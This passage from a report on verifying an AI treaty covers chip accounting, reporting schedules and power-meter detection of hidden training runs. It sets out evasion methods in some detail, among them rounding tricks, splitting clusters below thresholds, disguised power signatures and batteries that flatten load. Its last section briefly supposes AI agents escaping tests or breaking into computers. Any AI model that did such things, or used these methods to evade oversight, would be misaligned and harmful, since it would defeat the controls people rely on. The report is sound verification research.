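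Suppose a party starts building a secret site 540 days before a 29-day training run and receives the chips 90 days before the run. Quarterly data with an embargo could be 195 days old when governments receive them. Governments then need 44 days to analyse the data and respond, so the total delay could be 239 days.

| Event in the data | Time until the run ends | Result with quarterly data and an embargo |
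|---|---|---|
| Construction begins | 569 days | Action possible with at least 330 days left |
| Chips arrive | 119 days | Action may come 120 days too late |
| Run begins | 29 days | Action may come 210 days too late |

Monthly delivery reports with a one-day lag would be at most 31 days old. Acting on them could take 75 days in all, leaving 44 days before the run ended. Data on chip use would be too late on any reporting schedule, because responding takes longer than the run itself.

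The nuclear field has the same contrast between slow construction and fast production. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimate that a small secret plant for extracting plutonium could begin work four to six months after construction started and produce its first 10 kg about a week later. Inspectors would have a much better chance of finding the plant during construction. This is also a reason to ask for plans early, as the IAEA does by requiring states to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it.

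Old construction data can reveal a training run only if the violator needs a new site. A company that already owns 100,000 chips in a declared data centre can start a forbidden run without building or buying anything, so the verifier has to rely on up-to-date data about what those chips are doing. Cochran similarly argues that inspectors should assume a state with a declared reprocessing plant can divert separated plutonium unnoticed, and should shorten the deadline accordingly. Construction records would also miss a cluster that a party had hidden before the treaty began.

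Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they accept this risk in their draft treaty. It leaves the world's AI chips in place for permitted uses, so a country that openly abandoned the treaty could begin training quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Yearly reports would then probably be frequent enough.

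### How better algorithms shorten the deadline

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability level fall by a factor of three each year, and Epoch AI gives a range of two to six. The table shows how long 10,000 chips would need to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Years from now | FLOP needed fall by half each year | By a factor of 3 | By a factor of 6 |
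|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 289 days | 289 days | 289 days |
| 1 | 145 days | 96 days | 48 days |
| 2 | 72 days | 32 days | 8 days |
| 3 | 36 days | 11 days | 1.3 days |

Quarterly data with an embargo can be 195 days old. Today it would still arrive in time to reveal a training run before it ends, but at any of these rates it would be too late within a year. Quarterly data with a one-day lag would keep arriving in time for a year longer at the slowest rate than at the fastest, but even at the slowest rate it would be too late within two years.

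More chips would shorten the run further. If the violator's cluster also grew 2.5-fold a year, as newly sold computing capacity has, that growth and a threefold yearly gain from algorithms would together make the run 7.5 times shorter each year. The same run would take 39 days after one year and five days after two. A treaty that controlled the supply of chips could prevent much of the cluster's growth.

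None of this changes how long it takes to reach a fixed number of FLOP. If the treaty keeps its limit at 10^24, then in three years 10,000 chips will still take 2.9 days to reach it, but the resulting model will be more capable. The deadline shortens only if the body lowers the limit to prevent developers from training the most capable models. Even without a treaty, the largest commercial runs have not become shorter, because developers have used their gains to train better models. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

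The body could also reduce the number of chips that parties may keep outside monitored facilities. To offset a threefold improvement each year, the limit of 16 would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. After that, the body would have to monitor individual chips. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, which is one reason their draft also restricts research on better algorithms.

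Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A comparable discovery would shorten the 289-day run to 40 days, less than the 44 days allowed here for analysis and response. If the treaty text specified quarterly reports, the parties would have to renegotiate it after such a discovery, and anyone who knew the new method could be training in the meantime.

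## How coarse can chip and capacity totals be before a hidden cluster disappears in them?

Hidden chips can go unnoticed even in a report that arrives in time if its figures are too coarse. The larger the errors in a country's totals, the more chips it could hide. Nuclear inspectors have a standard method for calculating how much material could be hidden this way, and it works for chips too.

### A balance for chips

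The sum that the IAEA uses for plutonium applies to anything people can count or weigh:

chips unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, receives 600,000, and exports or scraps 50,000. It should have 1,550,000 at the end. If inspectors find 1,530,000, 20,000 are unaccounted for.

The IAEA glossary distinguishes separate items, such as numbered fuel assemblies, from bulk material, such as powders and liquids. For items, the balance should be exactly zero, and any other result must be investigated. For bulk material, inspectors expect a small difference because no measurement is perfect. Chips are items with serial numbers, so an exact register would reveal even one missing chip. If a country reports only rounded totals, the verifier has to treat its chips as bulk material and accept some difference.

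Exact registers can contain mistakes as well. As the mismatches in chemical trade totals showed, a difference can have many innocent causes.

A party can also falsify the entries. The glossary warns that a plant operator could use unverified discards to make the balance match any figure. If a country with 5 million chips falsely wrote off 3% of them as broken each year, it would remove 150,000 chips a year from its books, and the balance would still be zero. To catch this, inspectors would have to see the scrapped chips.

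### The smallest loss that a balance can reveal

When a balance contains errors, inspectors need a rule for how large a difference justifies an alarm. Burr, Bonner and colleagues describe the usual rule in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*. Analysts estimate the balance's standard deviation, σ, which measures the typical size of its error, and raise an alarm if the missing amount exceeds a chosen multiple of σ, usually two to three.

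With a multiple of 1.65, an honest party triggers a false alarm 5% of the time. But a loss of exactly 1.65σ would trigger the alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to reduce the apparent loss as to increase it. To reach a 95% detection probability, the loss must be another 1.65σ larger:

smallest detectable loss = 1.65σ + 1.65σ = 3.3σ

Suppose the error in a world balance has a standard deviation of 50,000 chips. That would be good accounting, at only 0.25% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count. The alarm would sound at about 82,000 missing chips, and a loss would have to reach about 165,000 chips to have a 95% chance of detection. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 165,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about four hours and repeat the largest known training run in three months.

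This calculation assumes that the errors follow a bell curve around zero, that analysts know σ, and that they look only for missing chips, not for a surplus. Accepting fewer false alarms raises the limit. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the example in the IAEA's glossary, the limit would be about 200,000. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Exercise 4*, a tutorial for nuclear accounting software, analysts commonly aim for 5% per year. To meet that target with a balance every quarter, the body could accept only about 1.3% each time, and the limit would be about 194,000.

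A new AI body would also have little experience from which to estimate σ. In one example from Burr and colleagues, inspectors have ten pairs of measurements from each of three earlier inspections. If they set the alarm at 1.65 times their estimate, there is only a 38% chance that the true false-alarm rate is 5% or less. To be 99% sure that it is, they need a multiple of 2.94, which in the chip example would raise the limit to about 230,000.

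The width of a published estimate's 90% range equals the smallest loss that someone using the estimate could detect, because both are 3.3σ. Epoch AI's range for Google's TPUs, 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, is 1.4 million wide. If that is a 90% range, someone relying on the estimate could miss the loss of more than a million H100-equivalents.

A test can have low error rates and still miss amounts small enough to matter. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) examined a detector that counts antineutrinos, particles a reactor emits at a rate that depends on its fuel. With 5% false alarms and 95% detection, it could reveal the removal of 73 kg of plutonium over 90 days, but the IAEA's goal is to detect the removal of 8 kg. The chip balance has the same problem, since 165,000 chips is over 10,000 times the number the draft treaty allows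 outside monitored facilities.

### What rounding adds

If a country rounds its balance to the nearest r chips, the rounding error can be anything from −r/2 to r/2. If every value in that range is equally likely, its standard deviation is r/√12. Analysts can combine it with the counting error:

total σ = √(σ² + r²/12)

With a counting error of 50,000, rounding to the nearest 100,000 raises the total error to about 58,000 and the detection limit to 190,000. Rounding to the nearest 500,000 raises them to about 153,000 and 500,000.

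These figures are approximate because they treat rounding as another bell-shaped error, whereas a rounded balance moves in steps. With a unit of 500,000, the published balance stays at zero until the apparent loss reaches 250,000. With a unit of 100,000, analysts can't raise the alarm at a published loss of 100,000, because an honest party would reach that 16% of the time. They have to wait for a published loss of 200,000, which means an apparent loss of at least 150,000. The table gives the exact results alongside the approximation.

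| Balance released | Approximate limit | Exact limit | Chance of detecting a loss of 165,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rounded | 165,000 | 165,000 | 95% |
| To the nearest 100,000 | 190,000 | 232,000 | 62% |
| To the nearest 500,000 | 500,000 | 332,000 | 4% |

The approximation is too low for the smaller unit and too high for the larger one. The last column is more worrying than either limit, because a party that knows about the rounding can choose a loss small enough for the rounding to hide.

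Coarse information doesn't have to weaken the test. If the country stated only whether its balance was above or below 82,000, the verifier could apply the 5% rule as before. This would work only if the boundary were set at the alarm level and somebody checked that the country had calculated the balance honestly.

The order of rounding and adding also matters. The IAEA tells operators to add up the weights of the items in a batch before they round. If a country rounded all four terms of the chip balance to the nearest 100,000 and the verifier then calculated the balance, the approximate limit would be 250,000 instead of 190,000. With a unit of 500,000, it would be about 960,000.

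Rounding site by site is riskier still, because a party can size its sites so that every count rounds down. If 100 sites each held 14,900 chips and rounded to the nearest 10,000, each would report 10,000, and together they would conceal 490,000 chips. Rounding their exact total to the nearest 100,000 could conceal at most 50,000, even though the two methods add the same uncertainty when the errors are random.

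Repeated rounding can also hide a slow loss. If 40,000 chips disappear each quarter and the country rounds each quarterly balance to the nearest 100,000, it reports zero every time, although 200,000 chips are missing after five quarters. The country should therefore round the running total instead. If it reports exact quarterly balances, the verifier can add them up itself. Each quarter's closing count is also the next quarter's opening count, so the errors in those counts cancel, and the sum of five balances may be almost as accurate as a single balance.

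### What a country total hides

In a national total, discrepancies at different sites can offset each other. If one site mistakenly counts 20,000 chips twice and another secretly removes 20,000, the country's balance is zero. With a balance for each site, inspectors would find a surplus at one and a shortage at the other.

But more detail does not always improve detection. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide to nuclear material balances, describes work by Avenhaus and Jaech on splitting a plant into smaller accounting areas. If a party takes a little from many areas, a test on the whole plant has the best chance of detecting the loss. Likewise, monthly balances are no better than a single three-month balance at revealing a loss spread over three months. Smaller areas and shorter periods still help locate a loss, and the finding does not apply to abrupt losses.

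Suppose a country has 100 sites, and the chip count at each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5,000. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is 50,000 chips, not 500,000. For a fair comparison, each method has an overall false-alarm rate of 5%.

| What the party removes | Chance that the country total reveals it | Chance that site balances reveal it |
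|---|---|---|
| 25,000 chips from one site | 13% | 96% |
| 1,650 chips from each of 100 sites | 95% | 15% |

A verifier with figures for each site can test both the individual sites and the total, because it can add the figures up. With only the total, it can run only the second test, and it will usually miss a party that strips the chips from a single site.

The errors may not be independent. If all 100 sites switched to a new counting method in the same year and each recorded 5,000 fewer chips as a result, the country would appear to be missing 500,000. Sandia National Laboratories explains that a consistently wrong method causes less trouble, because the same error appears in the opening and closing stock and largely cancels.

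Public health researchers have tested how replacing exact locations with areas affects cluster detection. In *Privacy protection versus cluster detection in spatial epidemiology*, Olson, Grannis and Mandl (2006) added simulated outbreaks, each a group of extra patients who lived close together, to real records of visits to a hospital emergency department. They then ran a standard search for clusters on three versions of the data. The first used exact home addresses, the second placed every patient at the centre of their ZIP code, and the third placed them at the centre of their census tract, a smaller statistical area.

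With exact addresses, the search found more outbreaks and located them more accurately, with fewer unrelated patients in the cluster. The advantage was greatest when boundaries split an outbreak's patients among several areas.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a few streets normally produce four emergency visits a day, with a standard deviation of two. Twelve extra visits would be six standard deviations above normal. In a ZIP code with 100 visits a day and a standard deviation of ten, the same twelve would be only 1.2 standard deviations above normal. Split equally among four such ZIP codes, they would raise each by 0.3 standard deviations, which is too small to notice.

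A group of small data centres near a provincial border could disappear from provincial electricity totals in the same way. A violator who knew the reporting areas could also place its sites on both sides of a boundary to avoid detection, whereas patients do not choose their addresses for that reason. The loss of detection could therefore be greater for chips than it was in the experiment.

### What size bands and reporting limits hide

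An open top band can make a balance almost meaningless. Suppose a country should have 900,000 chips based on its imports, and it declares five sites in the band "over 50,000". Those sites must hold at least 250,000 chips and could hold all 900,000, so anything from zero to 650,000 could be missing. The EU's top band, over 10 MW, has the same weakness.

Closed bands are better, but only if nobody exploits them. Suppose 30 sites fall in a band of 10,000 to 50,000 chips, with their sizes spread evenly across it. The standard deviation of their total is then about 63,000 chips. If the opening stock is known exactly, combining this with the counting error of 50,000 gives a detection limit of about 265,000 chips. But a site with 49,000 chips could lose 38,000 and stay in its band. If all 30 sites did this, 1.1 million chips would disappear without changing any entry.

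A reporting threshold can also hide a cluster. If owners have to report only sites with 10,000 chips or more, a party could split 100,000 chips across 20 sites of 5,000 and report none of them. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training, in which separate sites work on the same model, could let data centres of about that size carry out a large run together. They conclude that a verifier may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

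Deliveries to these small sites would still count as receipts in the national balance, so their chips would appear as unaccounted for. So would chips at lawful small sites. If analysts could estimate the number of lawful chips only with a standard deviation of 50,000, the detection limit would rise from 165,000 to about 233,000. Owners could reduce this uncertainty by reporting one exact total for all their small sites, without locations.

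### What inspectors can do with a list

With a list of individual chips, inspectors can look for missing ones without counting the entire stock. The IAEA has a formula for the number of items to check when an operator may have removed some but left them in its records:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items on the list, D is the number missing, and β is the accepted chance of failing to detect the violation, which is 5% for a 95% detection probability. The results for a country that declares 5 million chips are as follows.

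| Chips missing from the list | Chips to check at random |
|---|---|
| 165,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | about 1,500 |
| 100 | about 148,000 |

Inspectors could find out whether 165,000 chips were missing by trying to locate a sample of 91 by serial number. With only a national total, they would have no list of chips to sample from.

The method requires inspectors to choose the chips themselves and reach them before anyone can move substitutes into place. It can't reveal chips the country never listed. To find those, the verifier has to compare the list with production and trade records. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres.

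The IAEA matches the shipments of nuclear material that one state or plant reports with the receipts that another reports. Twice a year, it sends states the results and asks them to follow up where necessary. An AI body could match chips by serial number in the same way, which would prevent unrelated errors in two countries' trade totals from cancelling out.

### How large a hidden cluster could be today

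Some proposals for AI agreements limit the speed of a cluster as well as the size of a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits proposed in *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, both from 2025. The table converts these limits into numbers of H100s, at 10^15 operations a second each. The last column shows how accurate a balance must be to have a 95% chance of revealing a hidden cluster of that size.

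| Limit | Approximate number of H100s | Largest acceptable standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 16 | 5 chips |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 100 | 30 chips |
| *Keep the Future Human*, licence | 1,000 | 300 chips |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban | 10,000 | 3,000 chips |
| *Keep the Future Human*, ban | 100,000 | 30,000 chips |

A balance with an error of 50,000 chips isn't accurate enough for any of the five limits. It would reveal a violation of the 100,000-chip limit 64% of the time and of the 10,000-chip limit only 7% of the time, barely more than the false alarm rate. The monitoring limits need an exact register, because nobody could estimate the world's total to within 300 chips, let alone five.

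Public knowledge is much less accurate than this. Of the 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the rest are 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China as a whole and 3.36 million that belong to other owners, some of them known smaller companies. They expect further work could trace many of these but would still leave roughly a million chips without a known owner. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

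The world stock has grown since that count, and Epoch AI's figures imply a total of about 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. The million chips that would probably remain without a known owner were about 5% of the earlier stock, and the same share would now be about 2 million. Growth also weakens the balance, because an error of 0.25% would now be about 110,000 chips and the detection limit would be about 365,000.

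Most chips without a known owner probably belong to firms that nobody has had a reason to identify, rather than to anyone running a secret data centre. A million H100s in one place would also need about 1,000 MW, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. A smaller cluster would be easier for a violator to hide, but a satellite might still find it.

The usual estimate that satellites can find data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, rests on a single test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a more determined search might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

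Detection gets harder at about this size because smaller clusters can use ordinary cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled machinery. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so the cluster would stand out. A cluster of 1,000 could use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

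Electricity records have a similar limit. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to investigate one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Other electricity users can also look much like data centres on a meter. For example, the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which draw up to 500 MW.

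All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the cluster. If a state disguised the cooling equipment or put the chips inside an existing factory, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection by satellite, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The chip balance can't reliably reveal clusters of that size either, because its threshold is 165,000 chips. A monitoring body could still improve its chances by combining the two methods, because their errors are largely unrelated. If satellites had a 50% chance of finding a disguised cluster of 100,000 chips, adding the balance, which has a 64% chance, would raise the overall chance of detection to 82%.

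### How air measurements exposed hidden CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, relies heavily on national totals. Each government reports yearly how much of each controlled chemical it produced, imported and exported, and has nine months after the year ends to do so. One of the chemicals is CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Developing countries had to end production by 2010, and reported world production had been close to zero since 2006.

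Measurements of the air contradicted the reports. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues published the evidence in May 2018, in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. Atmospheric CFC-11 was still falling, but after 2012 it fell only about half as fast as in the previous ten years. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or about a quarter.

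Their calculation was also a balance, in which scientists use the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere and roughly how fast sunlight destroys it to work out how much must be entering. The extra 13,000 tonnes a year were only about 0.2% of the CFC-11 in the air. If the margin of 5,000 tonnes is one standard deviation, the smallest rise that would be detected 95% of the time is 16,500 tonnes a year, and a rise of 13,000 would be detected about 83% of the time.

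The national totals missed the gas because somebody made it in secret, not because the figures were rounded. More detailed reports from the same governments would probably have left it out too. A measurement that did not depend on the reports exposed it. For chips, the closest equivalent is a count at the packaging plants in Taiwan, through which nearly all advanced AI chips pass. The manufacturer's output would still include any chips that a country left out of its declaration.

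The evidence from air measurements was published more than five years after the rise began, partly because natural variation in the atmosphere made the rise hard to confirm. The global figures also could not show who was responsible. In July 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam.

In May 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues published *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, which located part of the source. They used two stations, in South Korea and Japan, that receive air from the Chinese mainland. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly because of increases around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The researchers could not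 trace the rest because much of the world has no station close enough.

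## How often must power readings be taken to tell training from other work?

Once inspectors have found a cluster, they still have to tell forbidden training from inference, which is the use of finished models to answer requests. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow inference. The two use electricity differently, but the clearest difference lasts only about a second, so even hourly readings don't show it.

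### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of chips each process a different part of the data. After every step they exchange their results, and no chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished. The chips draw more power while they compute than while they exchange results. Because they all do this at the same time, the whole site's power use rises and falls with each step.

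Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, estimate that a training cycle lasts about a second. In their model, which draws on published measurements, computing takes 55% to 80% of the cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Inference has no common cycle because requests arrive at irregular times and servers add new ones to the work in progress at every step, so power fluctuates at many frequencies at once.

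Some training cycles may be much faster. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a cycle length of 25 to 50 milliseconds, or 20 to 40 cycles a second.

### What sampling and averaging remove

A meter needs at least two readings per cycle to record both the high and the low. In a training run with a four-second cycle, for example, the site might draw 100 MW for three seconds and 70 MW for one.

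| Data | Successive values, in MW |
|---|---|
| A reading every second | 100, 100, 100, 70, 100, 100, 100, 70 |
| A reading every minute | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| A reading every hour | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| An average for each minute or hour | 92.5, 92.5, 92.5, 92.5 |

A minute contains exactly 15 of these four-second cycles, so readings taken once a minute all fall at the same point in the cycle. If the cycle lasted 4.1 seconds, the readings would vary, but they would show a false cycle of almost three minutes.

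Averaging removes the rhythm even if the meter itself works quickly. For a smooth wave with a cycle of c seconds, an average over t seconds preserves this fraction of the swing:

|sin(πt/c) / (πt/c)|

Averaging power readings over half a cycle preserves 64% of the swing in power, and averaging over a full cycle removes it entirely. Over longer intervals, the fraction preserved can't exceed c/(πt), where c is the length of the cycle and t is the length of the averaging interval. For a four-second cycle, that is about 2% with one-minute averages and 0.04% with hourly ones, far too little to stand out from ordinary changes in a site's power use.

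### Detecting the rhythm at a site's meter

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a single meter that measures a whole data centre. One large training run accounted for 90% of the computing equipment's peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt existing models, shared the rest. In the comparison case, inference replaced the large run while the small jobs continued. The detector therefore had to find one dominant run at a site where some training was always running.

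A real training cycle also changes speed, for example when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. They divided the recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measured how strongly the power fluctuated at each frequency, and looked for a strong frequency that changed only gradually from one piece to the next.

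With five-minute recordings and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, however much the cycle drifted. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the cycle was steady but only 23% when it drifted by a typical 0.4 cycles a second.

These results assume 20 readings a second. The researchers then made the meter slower or averaged its readings.

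| Readings per second | Averaging time | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 100% |
| 2 | none | nearly 100% |
| 1 | none | 33% |
| 0.5 | none | no better than chance |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

Two readings a second were enough even for the fastest cycles in the simulation, which last two thirds of a second, because the simulated meter falsely recorded them as slower cycles that the method could still follow. Some real meters filter out fast changes to prevent this effect, and they would need to take about 3.4 readings a second.

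Testing 60 large sites every five minutes with a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 170 false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the results of successive tests, aiming for at most one false alarm per 1,000 monitored runs. Restarting that procedure every day at 60 sites would produce about 22 false alarms a year.

Operators can try to disguise their training. The most effective disguise tested hid 73% of five-minute recordings, but the combined test detected 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. In a small experiment, this disguise required 93% more computation to train an equally good model. Since 100,000 H100s can reach the draft treaty's limit in seven hours, some disguised runs could still finish before the test detects them.

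An alarm shows that a site's power draw has a persistent rhythm, which work other than training can also cause. When the researchers simulated five non-training loads, including regular bursts of requests to a model and an oscillating power controller, their detection rules classified at least 97% of the recordings as training. The rhythm also doesn't show how large a training run is, which matters if an agreement permits small ones. An inspectorate could use an alarm as a reason to visit or ask for records, but not as proof of a violation.

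All the detection rates come from simulated data. The training part of the model has some support from published measurements, but the researchers designed the inference part themselves and have not compared it with a real site. If real inference has a more regular rhythm than they assumed, the method would produce more false alarms.

### What one reading a second can show inside the chips

One reading a second was too slow at the site's meter, but it was enough in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) because the readings came from the chips themselves. Nvidia chips continuously report their power use, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine such signals, none of which contains the model or its data.

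The researchers ran 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 others, such as scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts power recordings into categories, to tell training from everything else. It was right 98.2% of the time, missing 1.1% of the training and mistaking 3.06% of the other work for training. Five-second recordings worked almost as well as 30-second ones.

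The classifier can work with infrequent readings because it doesn't depend on the rhythm alone. For the same amount of text, training takes about three times as much computation as inference and uses memory differently. A site's power meter combines all the chips' power use into one figure and doesn't record their memory use.

Even an error rate of about 3% matters when training is rare. If 1% of the recordings from a site contained training, only about a quarter of the recordings that the classifier flagged as training would actually contain it. A verifier would have to combine results over time, as with the site meter.

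Disguises also make the classifier less reliable. In the hardest tests, people who had studied an earlier version of the classifier disguised the training. The improved version detected 43% to 87% of this disguised training when it had no earlier examples of the same disguise. An operator might also falsify the readings, because they pass through software it controls. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their conclusions depend on tamper-resistant hardware.

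Measuring power with a separate sensor avoids relying on the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Keeping only one reading in 256 made little difference, but that still left 39,000 readings a second. An inspectorate would also need physical access to the chips, and probably a permanent presence at the site.

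### What survives in hourly data

Hourly averages hide the rhythm but preserve the shape of the day. A training run can keep its chips near full power for weeks, whereas inference follows its users' working and sleeping hours. One measure of the difference is the *load factor*:

load factor = average power / peak power

*Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (Fatima and Li, 2026) uses load factors (average power as a percentage of peak power) of 98.7% for training, 92.3% for inference and 95.4% for a mixture. The figures come from a program that generates artificial load profiles, and each covers one selected weekday. They reflect what planners expect such sites to look like and don't measure how reliably anyone could tell real ones apart.

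A short interruption to training could remove the difference in daily load factor between training and inference. Mughees and colleagues report that idle chips still draw 20% to 25% of full power. A training run that used 100 MW for 22 hours and 25 MW for two hours while engineers fixed a fault would have a load factor of 93.8% for the day, which is closer to the inference figure than to the training figure.

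The load factor also depends on the interval between readings. The invented run with the four-second cycle has a load factor of 92.5% in readings taken every second but 100% in hourly averages. A verifier can therefore compare two sites' load factors only if their data use the same interval.

Sites that mix kinds of work are even harder to interpret. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) models a data centre in which inference has priority and other jobs wait for free chips. It uses records of 98,000 computing jobs at MIT and 44 million requests to Microsoft's language models. In the model, waiting jobs filled the gap when users made fewer requests, so total power could be steadier than with either type of work alone.

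This result conflicts with a simple reading of the load factors, which would put a mixed site between the other two. A steady total power draw might come from one very large training run or from many small jobs that fill the gaps around inference. The waiting jobs in the model are much smaller than a leading developer's training run, so a site with one dominant run might behave differently.

Fifteen-minute data preserve more of the evidence. In the model by Majumder and colleagues, power at mixed sites still changed considerably from one 15-minute interval to the next, even when it varied little overall. These changes would suggest that at least part of the site was serving users. But the model leaves out cooling and batteries, which could smooth the changes before they reached the site's meter.

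Hourly data are more useful when the verifier can compare them with what the operator has declared. If an operator declares that a site only does inference, but its power jumps from 60 to 100 MW one evening and stays there for 29 days, inspectors know which dates to ask about. A site already running at full power could switch from inference to training without this jump.

### What energy totals can rule out

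A monthly or yearly energy total doesn't show when the chips were busy, but it can put an upper limit on how much training a small site could have done. At 1 kW per H100 and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700 megawatt-hours. A site that used less than this in the reporting period probably did not complete such a run.

| Period covered by the total | Average power below which the total rules out the run |
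|---|---|
| One day | 29 MW |
| One month | 1 MW |
| One year | 80 kW |

A longer period weakens the test, because legitimate work can also use the same 700 megawatt-hours. A 10 MW site uses that much in about three days, so its monthly total can't show whether it spent three days on a forbidden run. One period's total also can't rule out a run that started in the period before.

These limits are approximate, because chips can do more work with the same energy. With the faster number format and 50% utilisation used earlier, the run would take only about 280 megawatt-hours. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in tests on A100 chips that power readings alone only weakly limit hidden computation when an operator can choose how efficiently the chips work.

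### What each interval can support

The shorter the interval, the more specific the question a verifier can answer.

| Power data for a whole site | What they can support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| At least two readings a second, averaged over no more than half a second | An alarm during a large training run | Whether the rhythm comes from training, and the size of the run |
| 15-minute averages | Signs of changing demand from users, and the times of large jumps | Whether steady work is training |
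| Hourly averages | Daily patterns, and a check on declared schedules | The same, with less evidence of short changes |
| Monthly or yearly totals | Ruling out large runs at small sites | What the chips did, and when |

One-minute averages of site data are little better than hourly ones for detecting a one-second rhythm, because both remove it. However, the fast readings can stay on site if the monitoring body can test them there before reducing their detail.

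### From a few chips to a whole site

Nobody has yet published a test of these methods at a data centre with thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with at most eight chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an H200. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), Vercellino, Willard and colleagues recorded power every tenth of a second on up to 16 machines with four H100s each, then used a model to estimate a whole facility's power use. They explain that large cloud companies rarely disclose such data.

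The rhythm should be easier to detect at a larger site. A single chip has no other chips to wait for, and Kimpson and colleagues found that the cycle changed the power of one A100 by only about 0.4%. When N chips work in step, their combined swing grows in proportion to N, while the total of their independent fluctuations grows only with √N. With 10,000 chips, the rhythm would therefore be 100 times larger relative to those fluctuations than with one chip.

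But a large site also has more equipment between the chips and the meter. Batteries can charge while the chips exchange results and discharge while they compute, which would leave a flat load at the meter. An operator might install them for a legitimate reason, since rapid swings in load cause problems for electricity grids. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the battery and the chips, or adding one to the battery. If the batteries are inside the server racks, the verifier would need many more meters, closer to the chips.

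There is some evidence that fast power swings can get past this equipment. Mughees and colleagues describe an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second on the grid in Northern Virginia, which the electricity company Dominion traced to a single data centre campus. Dominion's finding does not show that training caused the oscillation. A meter would need to take about 30 readings a second to record it properly. The minimum of two readings a second applies only to cycles that last roughly a second, so an agreement should set the rate after tests at real sites. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter but do not yet have the equipment.

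## How quickly must reports of AI incidents reach other countries?

A power meter may reveal a training run that an operator denies, but not that an AI agent has broken into another country's computers. Other countries usually learn of such an incident only if the victim, the developer or a government tells them. How soon they need to know depends on what they could still do in response.

### Warnings and statistics

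A *warning* contains what its recipients need in order to act, such as which software to update. A *statistic* shows a pattern, such as a rise in the number of agents that escape from tests. A warning soon goes out of date, but a statistic can still be useful years later.

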